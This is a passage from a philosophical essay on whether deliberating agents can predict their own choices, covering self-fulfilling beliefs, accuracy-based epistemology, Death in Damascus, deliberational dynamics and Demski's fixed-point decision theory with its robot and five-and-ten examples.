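She should buy the ticket and go to the party. The same is true at any price below £5. Above £5, she should stay at home and not buy it. If we read her credence off the highest price she would pay, it comes out at 5/10, or 0.5. Changing the size of the ticket gives a different answer:

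| Ticket pays | Highest price worth paying | Apparent credence |
|---|---|---|
| £4 | £0 | 0 |
| £10 | £5 | 0.5 |
| £50 | £45 | 0.9 |

These numbers depend only on the size of the ticket and on the £5 by which Nina prefers home to the party, not on how often she has gone to parties before. If she preferred the party, she should pay almost the full £10 for a £10 ticket, and the apparent credence would always be 1.

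So the bet fails as a measurement, but Nina may still have had a credence of 0.3 until her friend gave her a reason to go, just as the tyre in Ismael's example had a definite pressure before anyone attached the gauge. In Ismael's terms, a critic of Levi can call the bet a disturbance, while Levi needs it to show interference, meaning that there is no credence apart from the choice. The betting example doesn't settle which of them is right, unless we define credences as dispositions to bet.

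Levi also argued that self-prediction would make advice about choosing pointless. Suppose Nina is certain that she will choose the better option, and knows that staying at home is better. Then she is certain that she won't go to the party. Levi concludes that the party is no longer an option for her, so the rule "Choose the better option" has nothing left to exclude. But being certain that I won't do something differs from being certain that I can't. I am certain that I won't throw my phone into the river on the way home, even though I could.

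Wlodek Rabinowicz criticised Levi's thesis in 2002. According to Levi's summary in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Rabinowicz held that nobody had made a compelling case for the thesis, and that even if it were true, it would matter less to game theory and theories of rational choice than its supporters think. Levi rejected both points.

Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He rejects arguments for the thesis based on agency, betting and decision theory. He also rejects the charge that self-prediction makes choice empty, and proposes several uses for credences about one's own options. Vavova reports in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek also finds absurd consequences in the thesis. One awkward consequence is that gaps in an agent's credences would spread. If Tomas had no credence that he would run, it is hard to see how he could have a credence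 that he would get wet, meet his neighbour in the park or be too tired to cook. Ismael's computer designers had the same difficulty when they tried to withhold a truth value from a claim about one word on a screen.

The gambler who gives his sister his bank card seems to be using a credence about his own conduct. Levi could reply that the gambler is deliberating about the card and only predicting his behaviour at the casino. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis much narrower, since most of what people want to know about their own future isn't what they are deciding at that moment.

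### Freedom to say what one will do

David Velleman's paper "Epistemic Freedom" (1989) offers a way to explain why deliberation feels different from prediction without denying that agents have credences. Suppose a café customer orders coffee nine times out of ten. A regular who knows this should predict that she will order coffee today. The customer can say "I'll have tea" or "I'll have coffee", and whichever she says will be true, provided she means it and the café has both. So she doesn't have to match what she says to the evidence. Velleman calls this licence *epistemic freedom*.

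He argues that we easily confuse this freedom with another kind, in which what we will do is not yet determined. The customer may correctly say either of two incompatible things just because her statement will bring about the order. The state of her brain a minute earlier might have determined that she would say "tea", and she would still have been right to ignore her record of ordering coffee.

James Joyce accepts that agents can have credences about their own acts. But he holds, in his Evidential Autonomy Thesis, that deliberating agents who regard themselves as free needn't proportion these credences to the evidence they had beforehand. For Joyce, because Tomas is choosing to run, he may be confident that he will, whatever the figures for other Saturdays are. Liu and Price argue that this is Levi's thesis in different words, and that the two sides appear to disagree because they use terms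 such as "belief", "prediction" and "intention" differently.

They make the same point about betting. If credences are betting dispositions, as in a model that goes back to Frank Ramsey, then deliberation excludes credences about one's own options. It is easy to extend the model so that it doesn't exclude them. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, also look for a valid core in the slogan. (DARC is Hájek's abbreviation for the claim that deliberation annihilates rational credences.)

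Nina's case supports their diagnosis. All parties can agree that the ticket doesn't measure how likely she is to go, that her friends can estimate this from her past behaviour, and that "I usually stay at home" isn't by itself a reason to stay at home. They can still disagree about whether to call an estimate a "credence" if she could make it but shouldn't use it in choosing. This question is only partly verbal, because a theory of choice that requires agents to consult such estimates will lead to different choices from one that forbids it.

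*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that a free agent's choice may sometimes be impossible for any predictor to predict, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. The claim is easy to accept when the agent will hear the prediction and may defy it. If the prediction stays secret, a supporter of the claim has to say what the full information leaves out.

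### Is the future open or only unknown?

Velleman's explanation is compatible with a future that is simply unknown to the agent. Ismael thinks this leaves something out. In *The Open Universe*, she follows the physicist Roger Penrose, who wrote in 1979 that besides knowing less about the future than about the past, we feel that we can affect the future but can't change the past.

Physics helps to explain why we know more about the past than about the future. The universe was once in a state of very low entropy, which means, roughly, that it was highly ordered. The present therefore contains many traces of the past and few comparable signs of the future. For example, we can tell from tracks in the snow which way the last skier went, but not which way the next one will go. According to Ismael, the traces our actions leave are what we call their effects, so our influence runs towards the future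 for the same reason that records are about the past.

Ismael compares two ways of encountering something new. A walker who comes round a bend sees a valley that was there all along, whereas Tomas's run depends on what he is now thinking about it. Any prediction he makes can become a reason to do something else. Ismael gives the example of someone who decides after a sleepless night to play it safe, hears their partner say "Oh, I knew you'd do that", and angrily does the opposite. She concludes that the future is open for an agent in a practical sense, not merely unknown.

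In a sympathetic commentary, Rovelli (2024) points out that the representation of the world as open is itself part of the world, because a physical system embodies it. His example is a deterministic chess computer that explores several continuations before it moves. Its future is open in the sense that it represents alternatives, and exploring them helps determine which one occurs. Rovelli had at first placed too much weight on paradoxes like the computer that can't truthfully answer "no". Ismael agrees with him that the argument doesn't need them. A thought that makes itself true affects the future just as much as one that makes itself false.

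### Angels who only watch

Price, in *The practical arrow*, objects that a being could represent itself, and even interfere with what it represents, without having any sense of control. He borrows two angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who watch the people of Berlin, and he changes them in stages:

1. The angels record and predict what happens in Berlin, but they want nothing and decide nothing.
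2. Each angel sits on one Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do.
3. The angel's predictions unsettle the Berliner in ways that the angel can't foresee, so some of them turn out false because the angel made them.
4. Instead of an angel and a Berliner, there is a single creature whose mind is related to its own body in the same way.

The last creature gathers information about itself, and its predictions interfere with its behaviour, but it never uses the information to get anything done. Price suggests that severe depression can be a little like this. The creature can ask what will happen if its body walks across a beach, and correctly expect footprints, without ever asking whether to walk there. In Price's terms, it is capable only of *enquiry*, in which it tries to fit its mind to the world, and not of *decision*, in which it would try to fit the world to its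 mind.

Price thinks Ismael presupposes deliberation without including it among her ingredients, which are self-reference and the physics of traces. Ismael largely agrees. She uses "agent" in a thin sense that covers anything whose behaviour is part of what happens, including a rock. Deliberation requires much more, including an internal organisation that exploits interference for the agent's own ends. She prefers to start with the thin sense and add to it step by step, because this makes it less mysterious how full agents appear. But Price's example shows that interference alone can't explain the sense that the future is up to us.

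Price's more substantial objection is that Ismael hasn't explained why we can't affect the past. Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to prefer a certain kind of doughnut. If a woman chooses that doughnut, an angel may take this as a sign that she grew up there. He may even hope she chooses it. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up.

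Price explains this by considering people who choose for such a reason. A woman from Hamburg who wanted to have had a Berlin childhood could choose the doughnut too, and the choice would no longer indicate where she grew up. Deliberation comes before the act, so it can break the link between the act and what usually precedes it. But if we raise a child in Berlin, the taste for doughnuts still follows. For Price, the difference between past and future therefore depends partly on the direction in which agents deliberate. If agents acted in a simulated world where entropy decreased toward what they call the future, their sense of control would not follow the direction of that world's entropy.

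Ismael at first saw little point in imagining agents who plug into a world from outside, but she now accepts Price's reasons for doing so. He wants to discourage people from treating the agent's direction in time as a feature of the external world, and to leave room for influence that runs backwards in time at the quantum level. She still stresses that the agent's direction is physically connected to the direction in which entropy increases. Real agents use energy and produce heat, so their deliberation has to run in the same direction as other processes that increase entropy. They also evolved to exploit records, which exist because entropy was low in the past. She explains the fixity of the past by a second kind of screening off. If some trace of the woman's childhood exists, such as an entry in a school register, then given that trace, her choice of doughnut makes no difference to the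 probability that she grew up in Berlin.

The two explanations can both be right. Price's explains why a choice made for the sake of the past would be useless, and Ismael's explains why physical agents all deliberate in the same direction in time. Ismael admits that physicists and philosophers are still working out the details of her explanation, including whether traces block all influence on the past or only almost all.

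### Pippa's two ways of thinking

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, doubt that interference explains much about why the future seems open. People have never been able to collect enough data or do enough calculation to predict the future in detail, including while the human sense of time was evolving. They argue that if unpredictability makes the future seem open, this practical limit is a sufficient explanation, and the fact that prediction is also impossible in principle adds nothing to it.

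They do think a machine can't predict itself in complete detail. The machine would need a representation of itself and extra processing power to use it, which would make it a larger machine with more to predict, and so on. Quines show that a machine can contain its complete description without endless copies. But their conclusion is more secure than the argument about size suggests, because a machine that simulated every step of its own operation would also have to simulate the simulation.

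We rarely want complete detail, though. In the main example, Pippa works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. She collects a lot of information and deliberates for some time. Her friend Janet thinks that Pippa is bound to stay in Michigan. During a tea break, Pippa thinks so too, because she knows what she is like. She then goes back to deliberating and decides to stay. She may even have renewed an expensive American visa before deciding, because she thought she would probably need it.

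Braddon-Mitchell and Miller explain this by supposing that one part of Pippa's mind deliberates while another predicts the result without affecting the deliberation. The deliberating part can't predict its own decision except by reaching it. But if the other part can predict the decision, so can Pippa, and the future should seem less open to her than Ismael suggests.

Ismael replies that she never meant interference to explain everything about how we experience time. She also accepts that people can predict themselves, just as her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant. But she stresses that Pippa could use the prediction as a reason to go to Hong Kong. Other people can protect their predictions from this only by keeping them secret, and for Ismael that is the sense in which the decision is Pippa's. If the prediction and the decision disagree, the prediction is wrong.

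This is a good account of what makes a decision Pippa's own, but a weaker argument that she can't know the decision in advance. Ismael's switch always does the opposite of the prediction it receives, while Pippa is only able to do so. I can know that the 8:15 train will leave on time even though the driver could refuse to start it. Similarly, if Pippa has good enough evidence that she will stay and no inclination to defy it, the possibility of defiance doesn't seem to stop her from knowing that she will stay.

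The question is partly empirical. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller propose testing whether people who can observe their own deliberation without affecting it also have a different sense of time, and Ismael likes the idea. Psychological studies already show that people vary in how much they agree that time seems to pass.

### The detective and the patient

Zhu objects to Ismael's move from unstable appearances to unstable facts, and asks why we can't say that a person who keeps changing their mind has different views at different times about one fixed fact. Ismael answers with two cases. A detective suspects a burglar on Monday, the victim's husband on Tuesday and the butler on Wednesday. A patient lies awake choosing between a risky operation and a lifetime of medicine, and changes their mind every hour. Who committed the crime doesn't depend on what the detective thinks, but whether the operation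 takes place depends on what the patient decides.

The cases show that the patient isn't in the detective's position, but not that there is no fact about the operation before the decision. The colour a fence will have tomorrow depends on what the painter does today, and we can still say that it will be green. Zhu could accept that the operation depends on the decision without concluding that there is no fact about it beforehand.

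Zhu also worries that Ismael's reasoning would make the past unstable. If traces fix the past, then the past might change when people discover new traces or destroy old ones. Ismael replies that traces include anything a physically possible process could reveal, not only the records in museums and history books, whether or not anybody has the right instrument. So where people lack evidence about the past, they should regard themselves as ignorant. She concedes that a full account would also have to explain how techniques such as radiometric dating produce records of events that left no visible trace.

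In a footnote to her reply, Ismael clarifies that she uses "stability" to mean a relation between an event and a particular act of representing it at a particular time. This gives her a defensible answer to Zhu, but it is more modest than her remark that the future itself "hangs in the balance" while someone deliberates. Whether an operation will take place is open for the patient, because the patient's thinking about whether it will happen helps settle it, while a stranger in the next bed who can't influence the patient may simply not know.

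## Which belief or act is rational when holding it changes the facts?

A belief that affects its own truth is harder to settle than a choice such as whether to have an operation. A patient can make that choice by weighing the reasons for and against it, but we normally form beliefs by looking at the facts, and here the facts depend on the belief.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described several cases of this kind in 2013. In one, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will reach the other side is x, his chance of reaching it is also x. The response function is f(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the chance he has when he holds it.

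We could try to choose between these credences by their accuracy. Each credence x matches the chance of success, so its expected squared error comes only from uncertainty about the outcome and equals x(1 − x). This is 0.25 at x = ½ and 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. If only accuracy mattered, the man should make himself certain, but being certain that he will fall would be just as good as being certain that he will land. He wants to live, which gives him a reason to want to believe that he will land but is not evidence that the belief is true.

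### Emily and the summerhouse

Some philosophers hope to justify the rules of rational belief, including the laws of probability, by showing that people who follow them have more accurate credences. Greaves's most troublesome case for this programme is about Emily, who sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child on the grass is y, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − y/2. Suppose Emily's credences about the ten match these probabilities. Her expected total squared error is then

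(1 − y)² + 10 × (y/2)(1 − y/2)

| Credence that a child is on the grass | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Expected total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Emily would have the most accurate credences overall if she denied the existence of a child she can plainly see. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, and few people think she would be rational to take it.

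Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that we must distinguish the act of adopting credences, which is good if it has good effects, from the state of having them, which is good if it fits the facts. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he takes margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record, and she can't correct it by swapping his margarine for butter.

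Suppose Emily has taken the bribe, so that she has credence 0 in the child on the grass and credence 1 in each of the ten other children coming out. She knows that credence 1 in all eleven would be more accurate as things stand, but that if she switched to those credences, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out. If she cares only about accuracy, she should be glad she took the bribe and still think that another credal state fits the facts better. Konek and Levinstein hold that only the comparison of states bears on whether her beliefs are rational. On their view, a person is epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to estimate that some other state is more accurate than her own.

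They apply this test to an employee whose boss likes to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. In a harsher version, her chance is 1 if x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Case | Chance of the event, given credence x in it | Credences that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The leap | x | All |
| The child on the grass | 1 | 1 |
| The insecure boss | 1 − x | 0.5 |
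| The harsher boss | 1 if x < 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |

In each row, the credences that pass the test are the fixed points of the response function, but the test doesn't include a method for reaching them. If the employee with the insecure boss keeps switching to the credence that matches her current chance, she will go back and forth like the forecaster, whose response function was also 1 − x. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think epistemic rationality is about which states are bad to be in, not what to do.

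Someone who wants to give his partner a birthday present she wants could find out what she would like, or he could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may produce a match more reliably, but it does so by changing her wants, when he should be changing his choice of present.

The problem with this reply is that an Emily who has taken the bribe is certain there is no child on the grass, so her state is perfectly accurate by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a rule that she should estimate accuracy using the chances she knows about, even where her own credences differ from them. They concede that the rule would give the wrong answer if someone bribed her to have false credences about the chances. Their verdict on Emily is right, but it seems to rest mostly on the evidence in front of her. We can see that she ought to believe the child is there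 without comparing the accuracy of different states.

### A sentence that rewards incoherence

Michael Caie (2013) used a case like the harsher boss to argue that rational people sometimes have to break the laws of probability. Let A be a sentence that is true exactly when one's credence in A is below 0.5. It is a version of Rosa's "I do not believe this sentence" for degrees of belief.

Caie judges credences by how accurate they would be if the person adopted them. We can do this by adding the squared errors for A and for its negation, not-A. The laws of probability require the two credences to add up to 1, so they have the form x and 1 − x. If x is below 0.5, A is true, both credences are off by 1 − x, and the total is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. If x is 0.5 or higher, A is false, both credences are off by x, and the total is 2x², which is at least 0.5. The best coherent choice is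 therefore 0.5 for each sentence. But an incoherent pair does better:

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Is A true? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

No pair of credences is more accurate than 0.5 in A and 1 in not-A, because any credence in A is at least 0.5 away from the truth and the credence in not-A is already perfect. But someone with these credences is certain that A is false and also thinks that A is as likely as not.

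*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) argues that we should reject Caie's way of judging credences because it has even stranger consequences. Caie's method can require people to be wrong about their own credences, to have different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and even to have negative credences. For example, if A is Caie's own sentence, the most accurate credences are 0.5 in A and 0 in "A and A", even though the two are equivalent.

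The most accurate credence can be negative. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when one's credence in it is above −0.1 and below 0.5. Credences of 0.5 and −0.1 both make the sentence false, but the squared error is 0.25 for the first and only 0.01 for the second. No other credence has a smaller error than −0.1. We can't object that credences below 0 are impossible, because the ban on them is one of the laws that accuracy arguments are supposed to establish.

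Campbell-Moore also finds that the results depend on how we measure inaccuracy, and that judging credences by bets gives different results. Suppose someone has to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, at a price equal to her credence in A. If the price is below 50p, A is true, and she loses more than 50p by selling. If the price is 50p or more, A is false, and she loses the whole price by buying. Whatever her credence, a bookmaker who knows it can take at least 50p from her. Campbell-Moore suggests that she shouldn't bet at the odds her credences indicate. Nina's bet on whether she would go to the party was misleading in a similar way, because the ticket changed what she had reason to do.

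Campbell-Moore proposes instead that people judge possible credences using the credences they have now. Someone with credence 0.5 in A and in not-A then expects these credences to have the smallest error, and sees nothing to gain by raising her credence in not-A to 1. This removes the reward for violating the laws of probability. But if she knows her own credence and how the truth of A depends on it, she can work out that A is false. If she then lowers her credence in A to 0, A becomes true, so the proposal still doesn't give her a stable credence in A.

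One response is to stop looking for a single number. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about such sentences, and represents suspended judgment by imprecise credences, which are ranges or sets of numbers. This fits the thought that the agent always has evidence both for and against such sentences. But we still need to decide whether a range such as 0.3 to 0.7 counts as "below 0.5". If it doesn't, A is false, and an agent who knows that her credence is imprecise in this way can work that out.

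Konek and Levinstein accept that every credence in such a case is irrational. They think that this can happen with choices too, and imagine two buttons that pay money into Betsy's bank account after reading her preferences:

| Betsy's preference | Button A pays | Button B pays |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers A | $50 | $100 |
| She prefers B | $100 | $50 |
| She prefers neither | $10 | $0 |

Whatever Betsy prefers, she ought to prefer something else. Konek and Levinstein blame this on the world rather than on the standard of rationality. Still, she gets $50 if she has a firm preference and acts on it, and at most $10 if she has none. So a person who can't avoid being irrational may still have good reasons to be irrational in one way rather than another.

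### Death in Damascus

Choices can also be unstable when people's credences about their own acts affect which act looks best. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper took an example from an old story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death goes to the other city. But Death works from an appointment book that correctly predicts where each person will be.

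Suppose the man values survival at 10 and the journey to Aleppo at −1. Decision theorists disagree about how he should compare his options. In *evidential decision theory*, he evaluates each act by what he should expect if he learned that he had performed it. He would die in either city, so going to Aleppo has a value of −1, staying has a value of 0, and he should stay.

In *causal decision theory*, he considers only what his act would bring about. The entry in the book is already there, and nothing he does now will change it. Let q be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Since he knows that the book is right, q is also his credence that Death will be in Aleppo. The values are then:

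- Aleppo: 10(1 − q) − 1 = 9 − 10q
- Damascus: 10q

They are equal when 9 − 10q = 10q, so q = 0.45.

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 |

When q is below 0.45, Aleppo looks better, but it looks worse as the man becomes more confident that he will go there. When q is above 0.45, the same happens with Damascus. If he always became certain of doing whatever looked better, he would alternate between the two cities like the drivers on the ring road.

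At exactly 0.45, however, both acts are equally good, so any probability of going to Aleppo is a reasonable response. If we include all these responses, the function's value at 0.45 is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and Kakutani's theorem covers functions of this kind. Since 0.45 belongs to that interval, it is a fixed point.

The man dies whichever theory he follows. The values of 4.5 are also odd, since he is certain that he will die wherever he goes. They come from treating Death's location as settled independently of his choice, although he knows that the two always match.

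### Deliberating towards an equilibrium

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms worked out how an agent could reach such a fixed point. He assumes, contrary to Levi, that agents have credences about the acts they are considering. An agent calculates how good each act looks, moves some credence towards the acts that look better, then recalculates with the new credences. Deliberation ends when the agent has no reason to change them further.

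For example, suppose the man in Damascus raises his credence in the better-looking act by 0.02 for every unit it is ahead. If he starts with q = 0.2, Aleppo is ahead by 5, so q rises to 0.3. It then rises to 0.36, 0.396 and 0.418, and keeps approaching 0.45. If he moved by 0.12 per unit instead, he would overshoot. Starting from 0.4, he would go to 0.52, 0.352 and 0.587, getting further from 0.45 each time, like the pollster who always announced the latest result.

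James Joyce (2012) gives a reason to go through this process. At q = 0.2, the man prefers Aleppo, but this preference is itself evidence that he will go there and that Death is waiting for him there. If he leaves at once, he ignores evidence he could have had without giving anything up. Joyce holds that he should act only on an evaluation that takes all such evidence into account, which here is the evaluation at q = 0.45. Frank Arntzenius (2008) defended a deliberational theory partly because he thought rational people shouldn't be able to foresee regretting their decisions.

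But the man has to be in one city or the other by tomorrow, and an equilibrium of credence doesn't determine which he should choose. A credence of 0.45 is his estimate of what he will do, not an instruction to toss a coin weighted 45 to 55. It is in equilibrium only because he has no reason to choose either act over the other.

Joyce answers that the man may pick either city, since they are equally good at the equilibrium. This protects him from criticism only until he picks. Once he is on the road to Aleppo and certain that he will arrive, Damascus looks better by 11 units. Joyce can reply that deliberation is over by then, and that the man had no better evidence when he chose. This reply is reasonable unless the man can turn back, in which case he has a new decision to make at each point along the road.

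Permitting either act also seems too lenient. Suppose the journey lowers the value of going to Aleppo by 9 instead of 1. The values of the two acts are now equal at q = 0.05, and the man may still pick Aleppo. He would be giving up nearly as much as survival is worth to him, for a journey he knows will end in his death. Evidential decision theory avoids this result, but its defenders have to explain why he should care what an act indicates about something he can't change.

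Greaves considered a version of this method for beliefs, in which a thinker repeatedly recalculates the expected accuracy of different credences until they have no reason to change their own. In the leap case, the method permits every credence, so it helps the man at the chasm no more than Konek and Levinstein's test does.

### Choosing the best fixed point

A more direct idea is to choose between beliefs according to people's wishes when the facts don't settle the choice. *FixDT* (Demski, 2023), a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, describes a decision theory that does this. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory", and Demski credits both the name and much of the idea to Scott Garrabrant.

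Most decision theories start with an agent's probabilities. In FixDT, the agent starts with a function b, which takes any probabilities p that it might adopt and returns the probabilities b(p) that would be correct if it adopted them. In other words, b is the agent's own view of the response function. The agent then chooses p under two constraints:

- *Epistemic constraint*: b(p) = p, so the agent may adopt only probabilities that would be correct once adopted.
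- *Instrumental constraint*: among the probabilities that satisfy b(p) = p, the agent chooses those with the highest expected utility.

At the chasm, every credence satisfies the epistemic constraint, and credence 1 has the highest expected utility for someone who wants to land safely, so the man should be confident. Emily can't take the bribe, because credence 0 that there is a child on the grass isn't a fixed point. FixDT therefore gives the same verdicts as Konek and Levinstein's account about which beliefs are acceptable, and adds a practical way to choose between them.

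It also gives an answer in the Damascus case. Suppose that the man's credence q in going to Aleppo controls what he does, and that he knows Death will be in the same city. Every value of q is then a fixed point. He dies at all of them, and the expected loss from travel is q, so the best fixed point is q = 0 and he stays at home. He reaches this evidential answer by comparing complete, consistent accounts of what will happen, rather than by asking what his journey would cause.

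If b has no fixed point, the agent can't satisfy the epistemic constraint. Demski therefore suggests requiring b to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. Demski argues that b can be continuous even for Caie's sentence A, whose truth value jumps when the credence reaches 0.5, because b represents how the agent forms its beliefs, not the objective facts. On this view, continuity can reflect a limit on how precisely the agent knows itself. For example, b could equal 1 up to a credence of 0.49 and then fall in a straight line to 0 at 0.51, which would give it a fixed point at 0.5.

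That restores a consistent belief, but b is wrong at the point the agent chooses, because A is false if the agent's credence in A is exactly 0.5. The agent avoids the contradiction only by being unsure which side of 0.5 its credence is on.

### Raising an arm by expecting it to rise

An agent that chooses its probabilities under FixDT may not need a separate way to choose its acts. Demski imagines wiring a robot's motor to the robot's belief about the motor, so that the motor turns on if the robot is confident that the motor will turn on. The belief that the motor will turn on and the belief that it will stay off are then both self-fulfilling, and the robot acts by choosing the one it prefers. In a human example from a reader's review printed with the post, an agent might discover that its arm goes up whenever it believes it will, and use this to move the arm wherever it likes.

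This is close to Ismael's account of Tomas, whose thought "I will run" is his decision to run. But Tomas already knows that running is up to him, whereas Demski wants the robot to find out for itself which things it controls. If its designers have to list those things, they might as well give it a list of possible acts, as other theories do.

The robot can learn this only from what happens, since it never observes a probability. Whether it succeeds depends on how the arm responds to credences near a fixed point. The reviewer gives two possible responses, where x is the robot's credence that the arm will go up:

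| Chance that the arm goes up | Fixed points | Result of repeatedly adopting the last value |
|---|---|---|
| ½ + ½∛(2x − 1) | 0, ½, 1 | 0.6, 0.79, 0.92, 0.97, … |
| ½ + ½(2x − 1)³ | 0, ½, 1 | 0.9, 0.76, 0.57, 0.50, … |

With the cube root, the fixed points at 0 and 1 are *attractive* (nearby credences lead towards them) and the one at ½ is *repulsive* (nearby credences lead away from it). With the cube, ½ is attractive and 0 and 1 are repulsive. Demski argues that an agent can learn about attractive fixed points. If the robot leans towards one, the arm moves in that direction even more often than the robot expected, so hypotheses that push further that way gain support.

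The reviewer works this out for an agent that watches two switches. The agent knows that it controls one and that the other moves at random, but not which is which. It gives each possibility a weight of ½, so its function b is the average of the functions for the two possibilities. With the cube-root response, it can consistently have a credence of about 0.68 that each switch will go up. The switch it controls then goes up about 85 percent of the time and the other about 50 percent, so it soon learns which one it controls. With the cube response, the only fixed point of the average is ½, so both switches go up half the time and the agent never learns which one it controls.

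### Hypotheses that never face a test

The agent can also become trapped at a bad fixed point. Demski describes a hypothesis that drags every probability halfway towards the bad point. We can try this at the chasm. In fact, the chance of success is x, but suppose that the man gives some weight w to the hypothesis that it is only x/2. His function b is then

b(x) = (1 − w)x + w(x/2) = x(1 − w/2)

For any w above 0, the only fixed point is 0. Even a tiny doubt about whether confidence works leaves him certain that he will fall. If he jumps, he falls. Both hypotheses predict this at x = 0, so he never gets evidence against the false one.

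Some of this difficulty affects every learner, since nobody can find out the effects of an act they never try. But an ordinary learner can try an act that it expects to go badly, whereas an agent under the epistemic constraint can't try a credence that its own function b rules out.

Demski considers biasing the agent's actions towards success. The idea comes from *active inference*, a theory on which agents act by making optimistic predictions and then fulfilling them. The designers could build an arm that responds to the robot's credences but shifts them towards better outcomes. The more the arm shifts them, the more of the decision it makes itself. If it always did whatever was best according to the robot's beliefs, we would be back to an ordinary decision theory.

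The alternative is to skew the credences. In Demski's example, a news network forecasts how many banks will suffer runs, and the actual number is always about 5 percent higher than the forecast. Honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, which causes more and more runs. If they cut every forecast by 10 percent, the number of runs would fall. But the forecasts would no longer be their real estimates, and viewers who noticed could undo the cut.

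### Five dollars or ten

The *five-and-ten problem* comes from research on agents that reason about their own programs. A robot can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note from a table, but not both. It looks for proofs of what it would get from each act and then takes the better one. Let S be this sentence:

If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0.

If the robot proves S, it takes the five. It therefore doesn't take the ten, and in standard logic an if-then sentence with a false first half is true, so S is true. The robot has taken the less valuable note without making a logical error.

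This can happen even to a robot that reasons perfectly. If the robot knows its own program, it can prove that proving S would lead it to take the five, which would make S true. Martin Löb (1955) showed that if a theory that includes arithmetic proves "If S is provable, then S", it also proves S. The robot can therefore prove S, and if it finds this proof before any other, it takes the five. S is a bad fixed point because believing it leads to the act that makes it true.

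Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a robot running FixDT has two hypotheses. They agree that taking the five yields $5, but one predicts $10 for taking the ten and the other predicts $0. If the pessimistic hypothesis has a weight of 0.6, taking the ten has an expected value of $4, so the robot takes the five and gets $5. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights stay the same and the robot takes the five next time too.

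Demski connects such difficulties with a trick for manipulating *futarchy*, a proposed form of government that makes decisions using betting markets. A rich trader who dislikes a policy bets heavily that it would be a disaster. The government then rejects the policy, and the organisers cancel the bets and return the money, so the trader has controlled the decision without risking anything. Demski thinks the best remedy may be a kind of decision market designed by Caspar Oesterheld, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

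The instrumental constraint also faces a practical objection. To choose the best fixed point, an agent has to find all of them, or at least be sure that it hasn't missed a better one. When a forecast covers many quantities and people react strongly to it, nobody knows a fast general method for finding even one fixed point. An agent that had to survey all its possible consistent beliefs about the world before acting would never complete even a simple action, such as raising an arm.

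### Agents as webs of beliefs

A proposal from June 2026 keeps the idea that acts are self-fulfilling beliefs but drops this search. It treats an agent as a web of beliefs, each of which must be consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with the whole web. The web includes beliefs about acts and beliefs about what kind of person one is, which can work as commitments. A former drinker who thinks of himself as sober, and celebrates each year he goes without alcohol, makes it easier for himself to stay sober. Sartre's gambler may have lacked such a web to support his resolution.

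The proposal treats goals as beliefs too, and it starts from a problem with the way active inference does this. Suppose a runner has a 36 percent chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4 percent chance if she doesn't. She has a credence of 0.25 that she will train, so her credence in winning is

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12

In active inference, she would pursue the goal of winning by fixing her credence in winning at a higher number. If she fixes it at 0.28, her beliefs are consistent when her credence in training is 0.75. That is an improvement, but she has no reason to stop there, since she would have a 36 percent chance of winning if she were certain to train. If she fixes her credence in winning at 0.5, no credence in training makes her beliefs consistent, so she would have to deceive herself about how much training helps.

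In a web of beliefs, the runner's desire to win is instead a small upward pull on her credence in winning. Evidence from her past races keeps the figures of 36 and 4 percent nearly fixed, but nothing fixes her credence that she will train, because any value of it would be self-fulfilling. Even a slight pull can therefore raise it almost to 1. A fully rational agent is the limiting case in which the pull is too weak to distort any belief about the evidence.

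The runner moves from her current credence toward what she wants, without comparing all the possible fixed points. This works because the response function for training is f(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point and nothing pushes hers back. It works less well for the robot's arm with the cube-root response, where 0 is an attractive fixed point. If the robot is certain that its arm won't go up, a pull of 0.01 raises its credence only to about 0.015. The fixed points that are easiest to learn about are therefore also hard to leave, and a robot without a global search may stay at a bad one.

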